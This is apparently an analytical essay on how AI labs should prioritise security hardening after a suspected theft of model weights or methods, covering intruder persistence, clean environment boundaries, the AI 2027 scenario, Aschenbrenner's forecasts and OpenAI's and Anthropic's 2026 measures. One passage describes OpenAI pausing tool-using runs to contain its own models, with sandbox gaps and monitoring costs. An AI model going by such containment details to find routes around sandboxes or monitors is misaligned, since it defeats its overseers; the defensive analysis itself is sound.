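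A lab can choose its hardening date but can only estimate g. It should probably work harder on s, because if s is 0.9, hardening protects very little whatever the other inputs are. Even with g = 6 and a full year between T and A, the advantage would be only 1.2. The widths of the ranges don't show this effect. A lab with an s that high should put most of its effort into protecting weights.

Errors in several inputs can add up. If a lab hardens three months before A, with g = 1.5 and s = 0.9, the advantage is 1.01. If it hardens a year before A, with g = 7.5 and s = 0.3, the advantage is 4.1. A lab that reports a single figure to its board should say which inputs it chose.

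### Common errors

Labs can overstate the benefit of hardening by counting leaked material as protected. Suppose methods improved threefold in the year before A, and the lab hardened halfway through. The lab might credit hardening with protecting the whole threefold gain. But the thief already has the methods from the first six months, so hardening protects at most a 1.7-fold gain, or 1.3-fold if the thief learns half of the rest. Labs make the same mistake with weights when they move an old model to a safer server and list it as secure. The move protects the weights only from future theft.

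Treating an old theft as a total loss is the opposite mistake. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote of the money and talent America will invest in AI that "none of that matters" if China or others can simply steal the weights or key secrets. This is a useful warning before a theft, which is how he meant it, but a lab that applied it to a past theft would conclude that hardening was pointless. In the example, the rival starts with everything the lab had, and the lab still gets an advantage of 1.3 on its next model and 1.9 on the one a year later. Hardening also cuts the chance of losing the new model's weights from 22% to 5%.

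Both calculations are wrong if the intruder is still inside. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its discussions were concerned that many labs still have security closer to that of a university or a start-up, which leaves them open to undetected compromise. A lab may cancel every known credential and still miss a spy on its staff or a hidden program that collects the new passwords. In Dean's forecast, one Chinese spy keeps access at the leading US lab for months after the lab starts to restrict its staff.

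For anything the intruder can still read, T has not happened yet, and the advantage is 1. If the lab thinks there is a 30% chance of this, the average advantage is about 1.22, which matches neither outcome. It is more useful to give the outcomes separately, as a 70% chance of 1.32 and a 30% chance of 1, or no gain, because the lab can change the 30% by searching for the intruder.

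## Deciding what to harden first when older secrets may be gone

A lab that suspects an earlier theft should first search for intruders and cancel the credentials that still open its systems, because anyone who can still log in will see whatever it protects next. It should then protect the next model's weights and its newest methods, which hold most of the value that late hardening can save. Old documents come last because thieves have probably copied many of them and their technical content is going out of date.

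### The order of work

Before changing anything, the lab should copy its access logs to storage that an intruder cannot reach. Otherwise, routine deletion may destroy the only evidence of what was taken.

Urgent repairs should not wait for a complete list of the lab's systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people covered over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, while colleagues were still listing the company's systems and identifying their owners. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* gives other organisations a similar six-week plan and recommends that leaders pause lower-priority projects to free staff for it.

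Follow-up checks during the sprint showed that some repairs engineers had approved were not yet running on every machine. A thief can use a flaw until every machine has the repair, so the lab should repeat the attack after each repair. For a cancelled credential, that means trying the old key on every system that used to accept it.

Whether weights or methods should come next depends on what the lab's models can do. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that methods needed strong protection years before weights did. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them, while labs were already inventing the techniques that far more powerful models would need. That order was reasonable in 2024, but weights matter more now. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it began a large hardening effort in April partly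 because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

Because stolen weights can reveal some methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat adequate security for the weights as necessary for securing methods, which also need further measures. Labs can start the easier measures while they work on securing the weights. The researchers think the first two of their five security levels for methods would add little to daily work. The third adds formal rules for classifying documents, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, divided networks and supplier checks, and they think leading labs could probably start on it today.

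The newest methods are also the easiest to restrict, since few people have learned them yet. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more need the general idea. Suppose 1,000 employees can read the notes on 200 methods. If the lab limits the ten newest to 50 people each, it cuts the number of people who could leak any one of them by 95%, and everybody can still read the other 190.

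Some of the strongest measures must start early because they take the longest to finish. Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models advance in months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may later need the top two security levels to plan buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now.

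Such long projects tend to slip when urgent work competes for the same people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company postponed a trial of an extremely secure research environment from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on many ordinary improvements. This was probably the right choice, because an isolated network is of limited use while attackers have easier ways in, but a lab that makes the same choice every few months will never have the network.

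The easiest way to protect old documents from a second thief is to delete those that nobody needs. Old descriptions of methods that still seem unknown elsewhere, personal data on staff, and descriptions of unrepaired flaws deserve the same protection as new material.

### A clean boundary

A lab can set up a new environment for training its next models and recording new research, and keep it separate from older systems that a thief may have entered. Staff get new accounts and keys, use computers set up from scratch, and work only with tools the lab has checked. An intruder who could change files may have hidden a way back in, so the lab should review and rebuild old programs before moving them across. It should also check that nobody has altered files that cannot run, such as training text.

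Internal tools need this check too. According to NDTV, three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed tools such as its sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers test models. Employees often modified the tools and did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly. A lab that copied an unreviewed sandbox into a new environment would also copy any flaw a thief had already found in it.

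OpenAI attempted something close to a clean boundary in the summer of 2026, though mainly to contain its own models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the Hugging Face incident the company paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. They removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than only for a particular task. They designed the new network controls so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

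By 18 August, many workloads involving Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, had yet to move to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. OpenAI moved safety research first. A lab worried about theft could use the same procedure but start with the next model's training run and the code for its newest methods.

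Connections to the old systems can let an intruder past the boundary. If the new environment automatically downloads updates from the old code repository, an intruder there can send a malicious update. If it accepts logins from the company's old login service, whoever controls that service can create an account. Even two environments with no direct link can be connected through one employee's computer, which is how the LastPass thieves got the second key to the customer backup.

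Chat tools are harder to cut off because people like using them. A researcher may run an experiment in the new environment and then discuss the result with a colleague in the old company chat, which takes the method across the boundary without anyone breaking in. Dean names messaging platforms such as Slack as a route by which attackers could steal methods without an insider's help. Anthropic had spent the spring hardening the systems that hold its weights, yet in October Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's Slack messages through other companies' software. The new environment therefore needs its own chat and document tools, good enough that researchers don't drift back to the old ones.

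Each remaining connection adds to the risk. If each had an independent 2% chance a year of letting an intruder through, the chance of at least one failing in a year would be 18% with ten connections and 64% with 50. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to give every connection a named owner and a closing date. The boundary also doesn't stop a spy to whom the lab has given a valid account in the new environment.

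### Hardening after a theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, that seriously tightens its security only after a theft. In Dean's security supplement, about 2,000 employees can see much of the lab's most valuable new research through 2026. The company reaches roughly SL3 that year. Early in 2027 China, until then about six months behind, steals the weights of Agent-2, the lab's best model. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company harden its security.

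The lab spends the rest of the year catching up. It cuts the number of employees with access to the newest methods tenfold to 200 and then to about 100, and the last Chinese spy among them loses access in August. Moving the weights to SL5, the highest security level, takes about 12 months. The methods reach SL5 only in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

With Agent-2 already stolen, these measures can protect only later models, and they protect them poorly for most of 2027, when research in the scenario is speeding up and each month's methods are worth more than the last month's. If OpenBrain had begun the same programme a year earlier, it would have been near SL5 when Agent-2 was stolen. But it would also have slowed its research in 2026 without proof that anybody was trying to steal from it. Real labs face this difficulty. Dean's assumption that the government learns of the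 theft within a month is generous, since the CIA needed a year to learn of its own loss. If discovery took six months, every later step would slip by about five months.

One of Dean's forecasts fits the evidence so far. He expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 in 2026, close to what the Financial Times reported in December. But the scenario's dates are estimates rather than a schedule. Its writers added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

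### Aschenbrenner's forecast after two years

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would "leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) within 12 to 24 months, and that the failure would be irreversible. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

His description of the labs' security has held up well. He complained that the labs kept secrets on online services that were easy to hack, and outside researchers have since gained access to both OpenAI and Anthropic through such services. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next in September 2026, reported that independent researchers had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications.

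The leak is much harder to check. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer obtained an important training method from OpenAI or Anthropic by theft in those two years. Linwei Ding copied Google's files before the essay appeared, and Coxon's claim about spies was a personal judgement. But the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such theft happened.

Aschenbrenner also expected that American labs could be years ahead if they kept their secrets, an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. The measured gap is now about four to seven months, worth roughly two or three times as much computing power at most. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only seven months after the essay and relied on reinforcement learning, one of the techniques he had named as the likely next step. Leaked secrets could explain this, but so could DeepSeek's own research and distillation, which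 TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* mentions as the rumoured source of DeepSeek's progress. The small gap is therefore only weak evidence that he was right.

Aschenbrenner thought that only a government project could protect the most important weights from China, but that remedy has mostly not happened. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his dated predictions, commercial deals and looser export controls have moved policy away from the security response he expected. A lab deciding what to harden in late 2026 can treat a leak as likely without knowing whether his forecast came true.

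### Whether a rival can simply break in again

A rival that has stolen from a lab once may be able to do it again. It could stay away while the lab spends money on security, then mount a far larger operation when the lead really matters, for instance when the lab has a model that can do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner quoted a security specialist who thought that China could probably still steal the weights of such a model after a private crash programme on security, if it made the theft its top priority. A company that hardens its security alone may only delay a theft on that scale.

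Delaying the next theft is still valuable because models and methods lose value as they age. Suppose a state needs nine months after hardening to find a new way in, and a leading model is worth stealing for only six. The state would get in too late for that model and would find its successor, which by then would have stronger protection. Each new attempt also gives the lab another chance to detect the intrusion. And a rival only a few months behind has less to gain from a second theft, so it may decide not to risk exposing its best attack methods.

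Hardening also keeps out the many attackers who will never have the largest budgets. Doubt about stopping the best-funded attackers is a stronger reason to ask the government for help with the top security levels than to leave the lower ones undone.

### Whether secrecy costs too much

The other doubt is whether AI labs will slow down for security. NDTV reports that Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. According to the New York Times, when two OpenAI employees warned that nobody was properly monitoring tests of new models, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the release on time.

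Secrecy can also hinder research, because researchers who cannot read one another's notes may repeat failed experiments or miss a useful combination of methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture because it attracts staff and leads to new ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between secrecy and openness to be sharper for methods than for weights at the top security levels, where researchers might have to work in isolated facilities and accept limits on travel and communication.

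Aschenbrenner's reply was that American labs would do better to keep 90% of their research speed as an advantage over China than to keep none of it because spies took everything. This assumes that theft is certain and that hardening stops it completely. The comparison can allow for doubt about both. Let p be the chance that a rival steals the lab's new methods if the lab doesn't harden, e the share of such thefts that hardening prevents, and x the fraction by which hardening slows research. Hardening increases the lab's average lead over that rival if

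(1 − x)(1 − p(1 − e)) > 1 − p.

The left side is the average lead with hardening, and the right side is the average lead without it. Both are shares of the lead the lab would have at full speed with no theft. If hardening stops every theft, e is 1 and the condition becomes x < p, so a lab that thinks theft is 50% likely should accept any slowdown below 50%. The table gives the largest slowdown worth accepting.

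| Chance of theft without hardening (p) | Hardening stops every theft | Hardening stops half of thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The true limits are lower because the formula leaves out two losses. A lab that slows down loses ground to the rival's own research, which does not slow with it, and a lab that hardens alone also loses ground to every American competitor. DePue's remark describes this pressure accurately, and Aschenbrenner agreed that it exists. He called it a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab gains by avoiding a slowdown that all of them would be better off sharing. Common security requirements would remove much of the disadvantage of hardening first.

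He also argued that labs will have to harden eventually, and that doing it gradually will disrupt research less than a crash programme. OpenAI's paused workloads are a mild example of a crash programme, though nobody has measured how much a gradual one would have disrupted research.

His comparison with quantitative trading firms is less convincing. These firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, but many also bind departing staff with long non-compete agreements. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally will not enforce such agreements.

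Labs can preserve some open discussion by restricting their newest results first. Old research notes that have probably leaked can stay open to all staff, who lose access only to the newest results from other projects. Rivals would also value those results most.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In July 2025, TechRadar reported that OpenAI had restricted who could join sensitive projects, moved some proprietary technology to offline systems and begun blocking outside connections unless somebody approved them. A year later, Hacktron still reached the main code repository through employees' accounts, so these rules either did not cover the repository or did not work there.

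Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's internal security drive, reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* describes them as product engineers. The difference affects what OpenAI gave up, since product engineers build new features while production engineers usually keep existing services running. The engineers used Codex to investigate reported flaws, reproduce them and write fixes.

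In early November, after Reuters had asked about employees' warnings, OpenAI announced a second sprint, this time with Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers are to attack OpenAI's defences and check that repairs work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that outsiders can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000 for reporting a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

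Anthropic's company-wide effort began earlier, in April, before the summer's incidents. It took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked its model evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

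| Measure | Effect on future secrets | Effect on past loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with constant access to weights (Anthropic) | Strong for weights | A stolen account may lose its access |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default (Anthropic) | Strong for weights, weak for methods | None |
| Old configurations and shared services retired (Anthropic) | Moderate | Makes a thief's knowledge of those systems out of date |
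| Research moved to isolated environments (OpenAI) | Strong if staff and chat move too | Shuts out an intruder who remains in the old systems |
| Company-wide search for flaws (OpenAI) | Moderate | Repairs flaws that thieves may find in stolen code |
| Tests by Cathedral and higher rewards (India TV, Help Net Security) | Moderate | Only where testers find an old flaw |
| Central records of critical AI development (Anthropic) | Makes theft easier to detect | None, because they cannot restore missing logs |

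These ratings are judgements, since neither company has published enough to test them. The entries in the last column all concern repeat attacks. In their accounts, neither company describes a search for earlier thefts, though either could be running one privately. A lab in their position could have a few of the reassigned engineers check old logs and unexplained logins, with little effect on the rest of the programme.

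Both companies did more to protect weights than methods. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap gives no figure for the slowdown, which is x in the calculation above. That figure would be useful to every other lab.

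Anthropic aims to finish most of its long list of ordinary security improvements by 1 July 2027. A method its researchers find in January 2027 could therefore have weaker protection for six months, which may be most of the time a rival would want it. The company could protect such methods sooner by first completing the improvements that cover research code and internal chat.
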